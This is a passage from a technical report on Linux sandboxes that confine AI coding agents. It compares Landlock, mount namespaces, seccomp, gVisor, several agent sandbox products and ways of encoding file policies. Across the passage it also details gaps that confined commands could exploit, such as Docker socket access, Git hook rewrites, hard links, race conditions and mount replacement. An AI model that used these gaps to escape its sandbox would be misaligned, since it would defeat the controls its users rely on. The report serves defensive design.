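A bug in Landlock illustrates this. Suppose an administrator uses a bind mount to make the directory `/data/project` also available at `/work`. A program is working in `/work/sub` when somebody moves that directory to `/data/other/sub`. The program is still in `sub`, but going up from there no longer leads to `/work`. Landlock identified the correct file but did not combine the rights from both places correctly, and Salaün writes that a program could gain extra rights by renaming or linking files in this situation. The repaired version takes both hierarchies into account.

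Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the whole check also applies to Landlock, which is growing. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, reports 1,933 lines of code before that update. Half a year later, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, reports 2,571 lines, with tests covering 91.6 percent of them. Landlock is still small for a kernel component, but it also depends on the rest of the kernel to call it at the right places.

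### Twelve versions of the interface

Landlock entered Linux 5.13 in 2021 with file rules only and has gained features since. A program can ask the kernel which version of the interface (ABI) it supports:

| ABI | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rights to read, write, execute, list, create and remove files and directories. Moves between directories always fail. |
| 2 | Moves and links between directories, through `REFER` |
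| 3 | A right to truncate files, meaning to shorten or empty them |
| 4 | Rules for binding and connecting TCP ports |
| 5 | A right to send `ioctl` commands to devices |
| 6 | Limits on signals and on connections to abstract local sockets, which have no file path |
| 7 | Control over which refusals the kernel logs |
| 8 | Applying a ruleset to all threads of a process at once |
| 9 | A right to connect to local sockets that have a file path |
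| 10 | Rules for UDP ports, and a way to silence chosen log entries |
| 11 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same step as the ruleset |
| 12 | Restrictions on Linux capabilities (the separate pieces of root's power) and on namespaces |

Landlock gained TCP rules in Linux 6.7, according to Phoronix's *Landlock Access Controls Extended To Networking With Linux 6.7*. Versions 8 to 11 are part of the 2026 updates for Linux 7.0 to 7.3. Version 12 appears in the October 2026 documentation, but Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, was still asking another developer to review part of it in late July. A sandbox shouldn't rely on users' machines having version 12 yet.

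The Landlock version affects even simple file rules. On a kernel with version 1 or 2, Landlock cannot stop truncation, so a program with no right to write to a file may still be able to empty it. Salaün recommends that applications use whichever Landlock features the kernel supports and continue without the rest. His sample code continues normally even if the kernel has no Landlock. That makes sense for a document viewer that uses Landlock as extra protection. But if a launcher's users are told that files outside `/work` are safe, the launcher should check the version and, if it is too old, refuse to start or at least report the weaker protection.

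Before version 8, a ruleset applied only to the thread that installed it and to that thread's later children. A launcher avoids this problem by applying the ruleset in a new single-threaded process just before `execve`.

### What Landlock does not cover

Landlock cannot restrict `chdir`, `stat`, `flock`, `chmod`, `chown`, `setxattr`, `utime`, `fcntl` or `access`. A confined program can therefore learn that a key file exists and how large it is, even if it cannot open it. It can also change the permissions of files outside `/work` that the agent's user owns. An accidental `chmod` on a private key can make it readable to other users, after which `ssh` refuses to use it. A seccomp filter can block `chmod` and its variants, but it would block them for all files, including the programs that build scripts need to make executable.

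Files that the launcher opened before applying the ruleset also remain usable, so the launcher should close every descriptor that the command does not need. The terminal needs particular care because the command usually inherits it. On older systems, a sandboxed program could use `ioctl` to insert characters into the terminal's input, and a shell outside the sandbox would then run them as if the user had typed them.

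A program outside the sandbox can also pass an open file to a sandboxed program. Landlock checks a file when it is opened, not each time it is read or written, so the sandboxed program can use it. The socket restrictions in versions 6 and 9 reduce this risk by limiting which outside processes the sandboxed program can contact.

Network rules specify ports, not hosts. If a launcher allows TCP connections to port 443 so that a command can download packages, the command can also send data to any other server on that port.

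Path rules can only grant access, which is their most awkward limit. For example, an agent might be allowed to write anywhere in `/work` except `/work/.git`, where Git keeps its history and scripts that it runs automatically. A write rule on `/work` also covers `.git`, and no rule on `.git` or anything inside it can remove that access.

The launcher could instead list the permitted parts:

```
/work/src      all file rights
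/work/tests    all file rights
/work/.git     read, list
```

This protects `.git`, but the agent can no longer create `/work/README.md` or a new directory next to `src`. To allow that, the launcher would have to grant the right to create files in `/work`, which would also apply to `.git`. Adding another layer does not help, because each layer has the same problem. A rule that protects `~/.ssh` but permits reading the rest of the home directory needs a similar list, and the list will miss directories that the user creates later.

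Salaün recommends arranging files so that such exceptions aren't necessary, for instance by putting a read-only directory and a writable directory side by side. This is good advice for a new application, but an agent has to work with existing projects, and nearly all of them keep `.git` inside the directory the agent needs to change.

### Leaving files out of the tree

A mount namespace can express this exception. The launcher gives the command a private set of mounts and puts into it only what the command needs:

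1. It creates a user namespace and a mount namespace. Inside the user namespace, an ordinary user has the capabilities needed to mount things, but only in the new mount namespace.
2. It builds a new directory tree, with `/usr` and `/cache` as read-only bind mounts and `/work` as a writable one.
3. It mounts `/work/.git` over itself as read-only.
4. It makes this tree the root directory, detaches the old one, gives up its capabilities and starts the command.

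Alice's SSH keys now have no path, so calling `open` or `stat` on `/home/alice/.ssh/id_ed25519` fails because the kernel finds no such file. No monitor reads the path, so a thread can't evade a check by changing it. A symbolic link that changes during a call can lead only to another file in the same tree. In the package manager example, the formatter's write would fail because `/cache` is mounted read-only.

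Bind mounts work with whole files and directories, which can be absent, read-only or writable. A launcher can also hide a directory by mounting an empty one over it. It can't, however, let a program create files but not delete them. To let `git` write to a directory that `curl` may only read, it has to start the two programs with different mounts. Hiding files by name pattern, such as every file called `.env`, is also difficult because the launcher has to find them all at the start and will miss any that appear later.

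Mounts also have weaknesses that a path rule's author may not expect:

- **Hard links:** If a file in `/work` has another name in a read-only directory, a program can still change it through `/work`.
- **Moves:** Renaming or linking a file from one mount to another fails even if both are on the same disk. Tools such as `mv` then copy the file instead, which takes longer.
- **Replaced files:** Suppose the launcher hides `/work/.env` by mounting an empty file over it. If Alice's editor, running outside the sandbox, saves a new version by renaming it over the old one, current kernels remove the mount inside the sandbox. The command can then read the new `.env`.

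The last of these is similar to a semantic race, but the window lasts for the whole session. The command itself cannot replace the file, because the kernel does not let a process rename a file over a mount point in its own namespace. Hiding a whole directory that nobody replaces is therefore safer than hiding single files that an editor rewrites.

Salaün argues that namespaces can help build sandboxes but were not designed for access control, and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted programs manipulate them. An ordinary user who creates a user namespace gets access to kernel code that otherwise only root can use, so some administrators disable the feature. The launcher should therefore prevent the command from creating further namespaces, either with a seccomp filter that also refuses `clone3` or, in future, with version 12 of Landlock.

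Mounts and Landlock work well together. Mounts can take a directory such as `.git` out of a writable tree, and a process with Landlock file restrictions cannot mount anything or change the root with `pivot_root`. The launcher must therefore set up the mounts before it applies Landlock. Landlock rules work through bind mounts, since both paths lead to the same files. They do not carry over to an overlay file system, which containers use to combine several directories into one tree. Landlock treats the combined tree as separate from its parts, so the launcher has to attach its rules to the tree that the command will see.

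### gVisor

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the target and Linux. This kernel is an ordinary process that receives the target's system calls and carries most of them out with its own code, including path lookup. It copies a path from the target's memory and then uses its own copy, so the argument race has no effect. It also resolves the path and opens the file in the same operation, so links that change inside the sandbox can't separate a check from its use. For files on the real machine it still has to ask Linux, and it must open them as carefully as any broker if outside processes can change the same directories. Programs that make many system calls or open many small files run noticeably slower, and a program may fail if it needs a Linux feature that gVisor lacks.

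### The designs compared

In the following table, "closed" means that the target cannot use the race to bypass a file rule that the design supports. The cycle counts are the extra cycles that a trivial system call took in the tests by Jia and colleagues.

| Design | Argument race | Semantic race | Rules about earlier calls | Privilege needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp filter | Does not arise, because the filter cannot read paths | Cannot check paths, and descriptor numbers can change meaning | No | None, with `no_new_privs` | About 85 to 250 cycles per call |
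| ptrace or user notification, with the target's own call continuing | Open | Open | Yes, but the records may be wrong | None for the user's own programs | About 14,800 cycles per call with notification |
| User notification with on-behalf execution | Closed | Closed if the supervisor resolves paths safely | Yes | None for the user's own programs | As above, plus the supervisor's own calls |
| Ostia | Closed | Closed if the broker resolves paths safely | Yes | Root, to load the kernel module | Build 24.5% slower |
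| Landlock | Closed | Closed, because rules stay with directories | No, although a program can add restrictions as it runs | None, with `no_new_privs` | A walk up the directories at each check, and no exceptions inside a permitted directory |
| Mount namespace | Closed | Closed unless an outside process replaces a mount point | No | Root or a user namespace | Set-up at the start, and little afterwards |
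| gVisor | Closed | Closed inside the sandbox, and dependent on safe opening for shared host files | Possible with changes to its kernel | Root or a user namespace | Slower system calls and some incompatible programs |

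## How do current agent sandboxes enforce file and path rules?

Most current agent sandboxes enforce file rules with Landlock or mount namespaces. The five sandboxes in this table also use seccomp, but none relies on a seccomp-BPF filter to check paths.

| Sandbox on Linux | What enforces file rules | What seccomp does |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal | Mounts | Blocks network sockets |
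| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Mounts | Blocks local sockets, as an optional extra |
| OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents | Landlock | Helps to stop commands from gaining privileges |
| Landstrip, an open-source sandbox for coding agents | Landlock, with a supervisor for name patterns | Forwards calls to the supervisor |
| Sandlock, a research project | Landlock, with a supervisor for writes that the user may want to undo | Refuses some calls and forwards others to the supervisor |

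Codex and Claude Code set up their mounts with bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command in its own namespaces without needing root.

### Codex's change from Landlock to bubblewrap

Published accounts of Codex disagree about its file rules because OpenAI changed the default. OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* (August 2025) names Landlock and seccomp as the Linux mechanism. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (December 2025) describes the same mechanism, with Landlock restricting files and seccomp blocking the network.

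Both accounts were correct at the time, but OpenAI's *refactor*, a change to the Codex source code, later made bubblewrap the default and kept Landlock as an option that users have to turn on. The change dates from 11 March 2026, according to the history of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the README for this part of Codex, and is listed in the release notes for version 0.115.0.

Before March, bubblewrap was an experimental feature, off by default. OpenAI advertised it to users as stronger than Landlock alone, partly because it could keep `.git` and `.codex` read-only inside a writable workspace, an exception that cannot be written as Landlock rules.

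Some later descriptions are still unreliable. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, May 2026) shows bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock as three layers of one stack, but according to OpenAI's README, Codex uses Landlock only if the user sets `use_legacy_landlock`. Vaughan also describes Landlock as the fallback for kernels older than 5.13, the version that introduced it. According to the README, Codex uses a bundled copy of bubblewrap if the machine has none. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation page (May 2026) also lists bubblewrap as a prerequisite on Linux.

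### Mounts for files, seccomp for sockets

For a project in `/work`, Codex's default mounts look roughly like this:

```
--ro-bind  /             /               # whole machine, read-only
--bind     /work         /work           # project, writable
--ro-bind  /work/.git    /work/.git      # Git's data, read-only
--ro-bind  /work/.codex  /work/.codex    # Codex's settings, read-only
```

Bubblewrap applies its mount options in order, so each one overrides the earlier ones for its own directory. In some projects, `.git` is a small file that contains the path to the real repository directory, and Codex makes that directory read-only as well.

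A protected directory may not exist when the command starts. If `/work/.codex` is missing, bubblewrap can't make it read-only, and a command could create the directory and fill it with settings for the next session. Codex therefore mounts `/dev/null` on the first missing part of the path, so the command can't create a directory there. It does the same if part of a protected path is a symbolic link, presumably because a command could replace a link inside a writable directory.

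These mounts mainly limit writing. The first line makes the whole file system readable, so a command can read Alice's SSH keys unless her policy denies access to them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the network is off by default, so the command can't send the keys anywhere itself. But the command can still print them, and the agent program normally passes a command's output to the model.

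Codex uses seccomp for part of its network restriction. OpenAI describes a filter to block network access, which Codex normally combines with an empty network namespace. Codex can also let commands reach the internet through a proxy. In that mode, it sets up a bridge to the proxy and then uses seccomp to refuse new local sockets.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime for Claude Code divides the work similarly. According to its July 2026 documentation, bubblewrap enforces the file rules, a relay called socat carries network traffic to a proxy, and an optional seccomp filter blocks local sockets. According to Grida's third-party description, *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, the filter makes its check when a process tries to create a socket.

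The optional filter can matter for files too, because a read-only mount does not prevent a program from connecting to a local socket inside it. Suppose Alice is allowed to use Docker and the sandbox leaves Docker's socket visible. A command could connect to it and have Docker start a container that can write to the whole disk. A filter can't block only this connection, and refusing all local sockets breaks programs that use them harmlessly.

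A sandbox can also fail because of a bug in its own configuration code. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one that occurred when a policy listed no allowed domains. Users would expect such a policy to block all network access, but the runtime did not enforce it properly. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

### Landlock and the problem of name patterns

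NVIDIA's OpenShell uses Landlock to limit an agent to the paths declared in its policy. Seccomp and an unprivileged user account keep the agent from gaining more rights. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema*, users can change the network rules of a running sandbox but must destroy and recreate it to change its file rules. This is consistent with Landlock, which doesn't let any process loosen a ruleset already in force.

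NVIDIA also states that a symbolic link to an undeclared path gives no access to that path. This fits Landlock's design, which checks the file after the path lookup.

Jarkko Sakkinen wrote Landstrip, a newer project, partly to see how far Landlock could go. Its repository dates from 1 June 2026, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (2026). Landstrip reads a subset of the policy format of Anthropic's runtime, but on Linux it enforces the file rules with Landlock.

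If a policy allows writing in `/work` but not in `/work/.git`, Landstrip grants rights only on the rest of `/work`. This works for a directory whose name the user knows in advance, but not for a pattern such as `**/.env`, which matches any file called `.env`, because the agent may create matching files at any time.

Landstrip's supervisor handled only `bind` and `connect` in version 0.3.0, and Landstrip still fixed its file rules at launch in version 0.6.0. By version 0.17.36, the supervisor also intercepted `openat` and `openat2`. At each attempt to write, it resolved the real path and compared it with the patterns in the file rules. A user's rule protecting `.env` files now also covers files created after launch, but it depends on a user-space check.

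Landstrip's README does not specify whether the supervisor then opens the file itself or sends a continue response. With a continue response, another thread could change an approved `/work/notes` to `/work/.env` before the kernel reads the path. Landlock would not stop this, because `/work` is writable and its ruleset does not include the pattern. Landlock would still protect `/work/.git` and everything outside `/work`, so the program could at worst bypass the pattern rules.

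Landstrip 0.18.6, from August 2026, can also pause a file operation until the software that runs the agent has answered. This lets the software ask the user, but any race would stay open until the answer arrives. Sakkinen is aware of such problems. Writing about agents as adversaries, he concludes "Races cannot exist" because he worries more about how quickly agents react than about how clever they are.

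### How Sandlock divides the work

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) explains in more detail which decisions a supervisor can make safely. It describes the sandbox for which Wang proposed his kernel patches, but the published version runs without them and needs no root privileges or namespaces.

Sandlock assigns each rule to the earliest layer that can enforce it soundly:

| Rule | Layer | Reason |
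|---|---|---|
| "Read below `/usr`", "write below `/work`" | Landlock | Sandlock knows the directories before the command starts. |
| "Connect only to TCP port 443" | Landlock | The rule needs no host name. |
| "Never make this system call" | seccomp-BPF filter | The call number is enough. |
| "Connect only to this host" | Supervisor | The address is in the target's memory. |
| "Drop the network when the tests start" | Supervisor | The moment depends on what the command does. |
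| "Keep changes to files separate until I approve them" | Supervisor | Each write has to go to a different file. |

The first three kinds of rule need no supervisor while the command runs. If no layer can enforce a rule without a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

Sandlock also won't start unless the kernel supports at least version 6 of Landlock, which requires Linux 6.12, so users don't silently get weaker protection.

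### Connecting from a private copy

When a rule names a host, Sandlock makes the connection for the target. Suppose the target calls `connect` on descriptor 5:

1. The kernel puts the calling thread to sleep and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor uses `pidfd_getfd`, a system call that copies a descriptor from another process, to get its own descriptor for the target's socket.
3. It reads the address once from the target's memory and checks the notification's cookie before and after the read.
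4. It compares its copy of the address with the list of allowed destinations.
5. If the address is on the list, the supervisor calls `connect` with its own descriptor and its own copy of the address.

This connects the target's own socket. After step 3, another thread can no longer redirect the connection by overwriting the address or using `dup2` on descriptor 5.

Sandlock looks up each allowed host name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result, so an attacker can't redirect an approved connection by changing the name's address later. But many websites can share one address, and this check can't tell them apart. Sandlock can separate them by sending web traffic through a local proxy that reads the requests. For encrypted traffic, the command has to trust the sandbox's certificate authority.

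### Why the events contain no paths

An application that embeds Sandlock can supply a function that Sandlock calls before certain system calls run. The function receives the name of the call, some process IDs, the network destination and, for `execve`, the arguments of the new program. It can allow or deny the call, or tighten the rules for the rest of the run.

Wang and Zheng leave file paths out of this information because an application programmer could easily use them to write a check that looked correct but was open to the argument race. Without the path, the function can still record that a program is opening a file, but it can't base a decision on the file's name.

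The function can restrict a path during a run by adding a rule for it. In an example from the paper, it denies access to `/etc/shadow` when a new program starts. Wang and Zheng describe this as tightening rules that the kernel enforces, but they do not explain how it works for a running process. A process cannot add a Landlock layer to another process, and Landlock has no rule that denies access to one file inside a permitted directory. The supervisor probably has to enforce the new rule by intercepting file operations, so it would have to open files safely itself.

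### Making `execve` arguments safe to read

The supervisor can only allow `execve` with a continue response, so Sandlock makes sure that nobody changes the arguments before the kernel reads them again:

1. When the target calls `execve`, Sandlock searches `/proc` and its own list of processes for every thread and process that might share the caller's memory.
2. It stops all of them with ptrace.
3. It reads the arguments and passes them to the application's function.
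4. If the function allows the call, Sandlock lets the kernel continue while the others are still stopped.

A new thread or process could appear during the search, so Sandlock also uses ptrace to stop each new one before it runs any code and adds it to the list. Some systems restrict ptrace, for example with the Yama Linux Security Module. If Sandlock can't stop the other threads, `execve` fails with `EPERM`.

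Stopping the other threads can't block `execve` as it could block the opening of a named pipe, because `execve` doesn't depend on their work.

A gap may remain if the arguments are in memory mapped from a file. As Garfinkel warned, a process can change such memory by writing to the file. That process need not share memory with the caller, so a search for shared memory might miss it.

Even if Sandlock reads the arguments correctly, they are poor evidence of what a program will do. A hostile script can copy `curl` to a file called `helper`, or make the same network connection in Python. Wang and Zheng therefore describe argument inspection as a signal rather than a boundary, and use it to recognise when the work enters a new phase. For example, `npm install` needs the network to download packages, but the tests that run afterwards may not need it. When the function recognises the test program,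 it can remove network access.

This works well as long as the script starts the expected program. A malicious install script can act before the tests begin, while the network is still available.

When the user can divide a task in advance, Sandlock offers more reliable separation because it can run each command in a shell pipeline under its own rules. In the paper's example, `cat` may read a private data file and passes the contents to `tr`, which has no access to the file's directory. An attacker who takes over `tr` gets the data that `cat` sent but can't open other private files. A user could also give one stage access to secrets and another access to the network. Sandlock doesn't check what goes through the pipe, so the user must decide which stages may exchange data.

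### Writes that the user can discard

Sandlock can also run a command in copy-on-write mode, which leaves the original files unchanged until the command has finished. For example, if a command opens `/work/config.json` for writing, the supervisor intercepts `openat` and directs the write to a copy in a separate directory. If the command opens the file again for reading, it gets the changed copy, while unchanged files are still read from the originals. When the command lists a directory's contents, the supervisor merges the entries from the original and separate directories.

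At the end, the user can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. This helps with mistakes inside `/work`, where a path rule would permit every write.

In this mode the supervisor has to read paths from the target's memory, so it should open the chosen file itself and place the descriptor in the target. Wang and Zheng describe how Sandlock redirects reads and captures writes, but not how the target receives the file. Their table of intercepted calls includes `openat` but not `openat2`. Unless Sandlock handles `openat2` elsewhere, a program that uses it would either fail or change the original file, depending on the Landlock rules.

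Sandlock can instead use BranchFS, a separate file system that captures the writes, so the supervisor no longer has to intercept every file operation. With either method, discarding the changes restores only files. Sandlock can't take back a network request that the command has already sent.

### What the measurements cover

Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary, and all the figures come from their own tests on one machine with a six-core AMD processor. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup of `/bin/echo`, bringing the total to about 6 milliseconds. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. An agent may run dozens of short commands in a minute, so the difference could be noticeable.

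They also tested Redis and a program that exchanges small network messages:

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Redis response time that 99 percent of requests stay below | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |
| Typical time for a message and its reply, with a supervisor handling each send | 20 µs | 55 µs |

The differences in Redis throughput are within the normal variation between runs. This is expected, because Redis keeps its data in memory and the test used only Sandlock's default static rules, so the supervisor did little work. Landlock and the filter add almost no overhead to such a program, but the test doesn't measure how much copy-on-write mode would slow a build that opens thousands of files.

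The last row better shows how much time the supervisor adds. An extra 35 microseconds hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. It would matter more for a program that exchanges many small messages.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforced its rules, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted directories. All ten gave the expected result. Each was a single operation with a fixed outcome, and none used a second thread to try to change an argument, so the case for Sandlock's resistance to races still rests on its design. Common tools such as `make`, `node` and `pytest` ran without changes once they had access to their temporary directories, but Wang and Zheng leave a wider compatibility study for later.

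### Checks inside the agent program

An agent program can also check a request against the user's rules before carrying it out. The protection this gives depends on whether the program opens the file itself or starts a shell.

Many agents have a built-in tool for editing files. The model supplies a path, and the agent program opens the file. The program then acts as a broker, and its check can be sound if it resolves the path safely. Checking that the path string begins with `/work` is not enough, because `/work-private/key` does too. A background process from an earlier command might also replace a link after the program checks the path but before it opens the file.

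For a shell command, the agent program only has the text:

1. The model proposes `npm test`.
2. The agent program finds `npm test` on its list of permitted commands and starts a shell.
3. The shell starts `npm`, which starts the project's test script.
4. The test script calls `openat` for `/home/alice/.ssh/id_ed25519`.

The agent program is not involved in step 4. It checked only two words of text, neither of which was a path. Refusing any command that contains `.ssh` would not help, because the path is inside the test script, or the script may build it from smaller pieces. The text check has no race in the usual sense, since the command's text never changes, but it happens before the script has named the file.

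The kernel's restrictions do apply in step 4, because processes inherit them from the process that started them. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox covers `git`, package managers and test programs as well as Codex's built-in file operations.

Codex also has rules that match the beginning of a command's text and allow the command to run outside the sandbox, make Codex ask first, or forbid it. If Alice allows `npm test` to run outside the sandbox, the test script can open any file that she can. This may be reasonable for a project she trusts, but an agent that can edit the project can also edit the test script and so change what the approved command does.

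An agent program also needs code to pass its rules on to subagents, which are further instances of the agent that work on part of a task. In Codex version 0.115.0, OpenAI fixed several faults in how subagents inherited sandbox and network rules, including rules for writable directories that were symbolic links. A child process inherits mounts, Landlock rules and seccomp filters automatically, but the agent program still has to choose the right restrictions each time it starts a new sandbox.

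### Where designers disagree

Sandbox developers disagree most clearly over whether to use mounts or Landlock. OpenAI moved Codex to bubblewrap, and an OpenAI engineer later argued against returning to Landlock to work around a problem with old bubblewrap versions, saying this would weaken the default sandbox and break some policies. NVIDIA, Sakkinen, and Wang and Zheng built on Landlock instead.

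Mounts make it easy to add exceptions for paths such as `.git`, but bubblewrap needs permission to create a user namespace. Ubuntu 24.04 may refuse this, in which case OpenAI recommends loading an extra AppArmor profile. Users can also turn off Ubuntu's restriction, but that lets other programs on the machine create user namespaces too. Landlock doesn't need a user namespace, but it supports fewer kinds of rule unless a supervisor is added, as in Landstrip and Sandlock.

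Sandboxes also differ in what they let commands read by default. Codex and Landstrip let commands read everything unless the policy restricts it. OpenShell limits them to declared paths, and Wang and Zheng want a sandbox to deny access to the rest of the home directory by default. Allowing reads by default causes fewer failed builds, because compilers and package managers read files in many places, but it exposes any secret file the user forgets to restrict.

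Sandboxes also differ in how they resolve overlapping rules. Suppose a policy allows writing in `/repo`, denies it in `/repo/a` and allows it again in `/repo/a/b`. In Codex, the most specific rule wins, so `/repo/a/b` is writable. Landstrip 0.17.36 worked the same way, but in version 0.18.6 a denial always takes precedence, so `/repo/a/b` is no longer writable. The newer behavior is easier to reason about because no later entry can reopen a forbidden directory, but the same policy file may have a different effect after an update.

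Designers differ on whether a sandbox around individual commands is enough. Sakkinen recommends such a sandbox mainly for protecting files in the home directory, and advises also running the agent inside a disposable container, preferably with gVisor. Wang and Zheng consider Sandlock suitable for a developer's own machine but recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share the hardware. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic uses bubblewrap for Claude Code on Linux, gVisor for the Claude.ai website and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent.

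## How can a written file rule be turned into rules a sandbox can enforce?

Suppose Alice gives her agent this policy: "The agent may write only below /work, may not change /work/.git/hooks, may not read SSH keys, may run tests but not curl, and may not use the network after reading customer data." A colleague would probably follow it without asking questions, but a sandbox needs more precise rules because ordinary programs run into cases that each clause does not settle.

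A seccomp filter alone cannot enforce any of the five clauses as written. The table shows the closest rule it could apply.

| Clause | Closest seccomp rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write only below `/work` | Refuse all writing | The agent cannot save its work. |
| Do not change `/work/.git/hooks` | Refuse all writing | The same |
| Do not read SSH keys | Refuse to open any file | Most programs fail at startup because they cannot load their libraries. |
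| Run tests but not `curl` | Refuse internet sockets | `curl` starts but cannot connect. Tests that use a local web server fail too. |
| No network after reading customer data | Refuse internet sockets from the start | The agent cannot download anything, even before it reads the data. |

### Writing only below `/work`

The first clause could refer to names or to files. If `/work/data` is a symbolic link to `/srv/data`, a program that writes to `/work/data/a.csv` uses a name below `/work` but changes a file elsewhere. Alice probably wants the sandbox to refuse this write, and Landlock does, because it checks the file that the kernel finds after following the link.

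Hard links are harder to handle, because if a file in `/work` already has a second name outside, neither Landlock nor a mount will prevent a change through the name in `/work`. The launcher can look for such files before it starts the command, for example with `find /work -type f -links +1`. The list may be long, because some package managers fill a project with hard links to a shared store. Alice then has to either accept that the agent can change the store or have the package manager make copies instead.

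Landlock does not restrict descriptors opened earlier, according to Salaün, so the launcher should close all of them except the standard input and output streams. The agent program needs the command's output and may collect it in a log file outside `/work`.

"Write" could also include changing a file's permissions or timestamps, which Landlock cannot restrict. A read-only mount prevents these changes, so the launcher can mount everything outside `/work` read-only and add Landlock as a second layer.

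Compilers and test programs also need somewhere to put temporary files. ai-jail, an open-source sandbox for coding agents built on bubblewrap, gives each session an empty `/tmp` and a temporary home directory, both held in memory. Programs can write there, but their files disappear when the session ends. This satisfies the clause if Alice only cares about lasting changes. However, the agent can lose work, because it cannot tell that a repository it has cloned into the home directory is temporary.

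With these decisions, the clause becomes:

> Apart from its output streams and devices such as `/dev/null`, the command can make lasting changes only to files it reaches through the directory that was `/work` at the start. If such a file has a second name elsewhere, the change appears there too.

### Protecting the Git hooks

Git hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically, for example before each commit. If the agent could write a hook, Git would run it outside the sandbox the next time Alice committed.

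Landlock cannot make an exception inside a writable directory, so the launcher needs a read-only mount. Mounting only `hooks` read-only is not enough. The kernel refuses to rename a mount point, but it allows a command to rename a directory above one. A command could rename `.git` to `old` and build a new `.git` with a writable `hooks` directory. To prevent this, the launcher can turn `.git` into a mount point as well:

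```
--bind     /work             /work
--bind     /work/.git        /work/.git          # writable, but fixed in place
--ro-bind  /work/.git/hooks  /work/.git/hooks    # read-only
```

However, the `core.hooksPath` setting in `.git/config` can point Git to a different hooks directory, and the agent can change that setting with `git config`. Some projects use this setting to keep their hooks among the ordinary source files. In others, `.git/hooks/pre-commit` is a symbolic link to a script in `/work/tools`. In each case, the agent can change what Git will run without modifying `.git/hooks`.

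Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, which protects the setting too, but then the agent cannot commit from inside the sandbox. Hooks kept among the source files are still unprotected.

In a linked worktree, an extra working copy of a repository, `/work/.git` is a small file and the real Git data is in directories outside `/work`. ai-jail finds those directories and makes them available so that `git commit` works. If Alice wants this, she has to make an exception to her first clause.

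The sandbox can therefore promise less than Alice may have had in mind:

The command cannot add, change or delete anything through `/work/.git/hooks`, or replace that directory with another, but Git may still run code that the agent wrote.

### Keeping SSH keys unreadable

SSH keys are normally in `~/.ssh`, and a launcher can leave that directory out of the mount namespace, as ai-jail does. But Alice may have a backup of her home directory on another disk, or a server's key inside the project. A sandbox cannot identify the keys in these places unless she lists them.

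For secrets inside the project, ai-jail's `--mask` option puts an empty file in the secret's place, and `--deny-path` makes access fail with a permission error. A masked key may cause a confusing failure, because the program reads the file without an error but gets no content. Both options accept patterns such as `**/*.key`, but ai-jail applies them only to files that exist when it starts.

Alice also has to decide whether the command may use a key that it cannot read. With access to the socket of an SSH agent, the program that signs logins with her keys, a command could log in to Alice's servers without ever opening a key file. She may want that for `git push`. If she doesn't, the launcher must hide the socket as well:

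> The command cannot open the files in `~/.ssh` or connect to the SSH agent, but it can still read copies of the keys in any other directory it can access.

### Running tests but not `curl`

A launcher can make the `curl` command, which transfers data to and from web addresses, fail by mounting `/dev/null` over `/usr/bin/curl`. But a few lines of Python or JavaScript can make the same web requests. The agent may also write the tests itself, and in many languages these compile into new programs below `/work`. The sandbox has to let the agent run those programs, and one of them could be a replacement for `curl`.

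The clause therefore rules out a download tool by name without removing the ability to download. This may be enough if Alice just prefers another tool, since a cooperative agent will follow her preference.

If Alice wants to stop tests from fetching code or sending data, the launcher can run the tests in an empty network namespace. The tests can still use local servers that they start themselves, and `curl` doesn't need to be blocked because it can't reach other machines from there. Commands that install packages can run separately with network access.

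> Test commands cannot open network connections to other machines, whichever programs they run.

### No network after customer data

The last clause depends on the order of events. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, works out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's execution, and describes them with automata. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, the sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether the program has complied, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run. Access rules based on history meet these conditions, so a monitor can enforce Alice's clause in principle. It needs an automaton with two states:

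| State | Program opens customer data | Program uses the network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, and change to "exposed" | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Refuse |

A seccomp filter is equivalent to an automaton with only one state, but a supervisor that opens the customer files itself can track both states. The supervisor should keep one shared state for all processes in the sandbox, because they can exchange data through files.

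It is unclear when "after" ends. The command could save a copy of the data in `/work/cache`, and a command in tomorrow's session could upload it. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to keep the exposed state between sessions, or Alice would have to delete everything the exposed processes wrote.

The agent program also uses the network if its model runs on another company's servers. When a command prints a customer record, the agent normally sends that record to the model, even if the command had no network access. Alice must decide whether the rule forbids this. If it does, she has to withhold the output from the agent or run a model on her own machine.

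Course slides from Aarhus University (2025) list "No public output after secret input" as an example policy, which closely matches Alice's clause. They also list the policy that public output must not depend on secret input. This second policy is probably closer to what Alice wants, since she has no reason to forbid a download that reveals nothing about her customers. But a monitor cannot check it by watching one run, because the result depends on what the program would have sent if the secret data had been different. Alice's clause is stricter than necessary, but a monitor can enforce it.

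If the work is split into separate stages, as in Sandlock, the sandbox doesn't have to keep track of what a program has already done. The first stage can read the customer data and write a summary but has no network access, while the second has network access but can't open the data. A compromised first stage can still hide customer names in the summary, so someone has to review the summary before releasing it.

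> No command that can open customer data has network access. Commands with network access, and any model outside Alice's machine, receive only output that she has released.

### When another process opens the file

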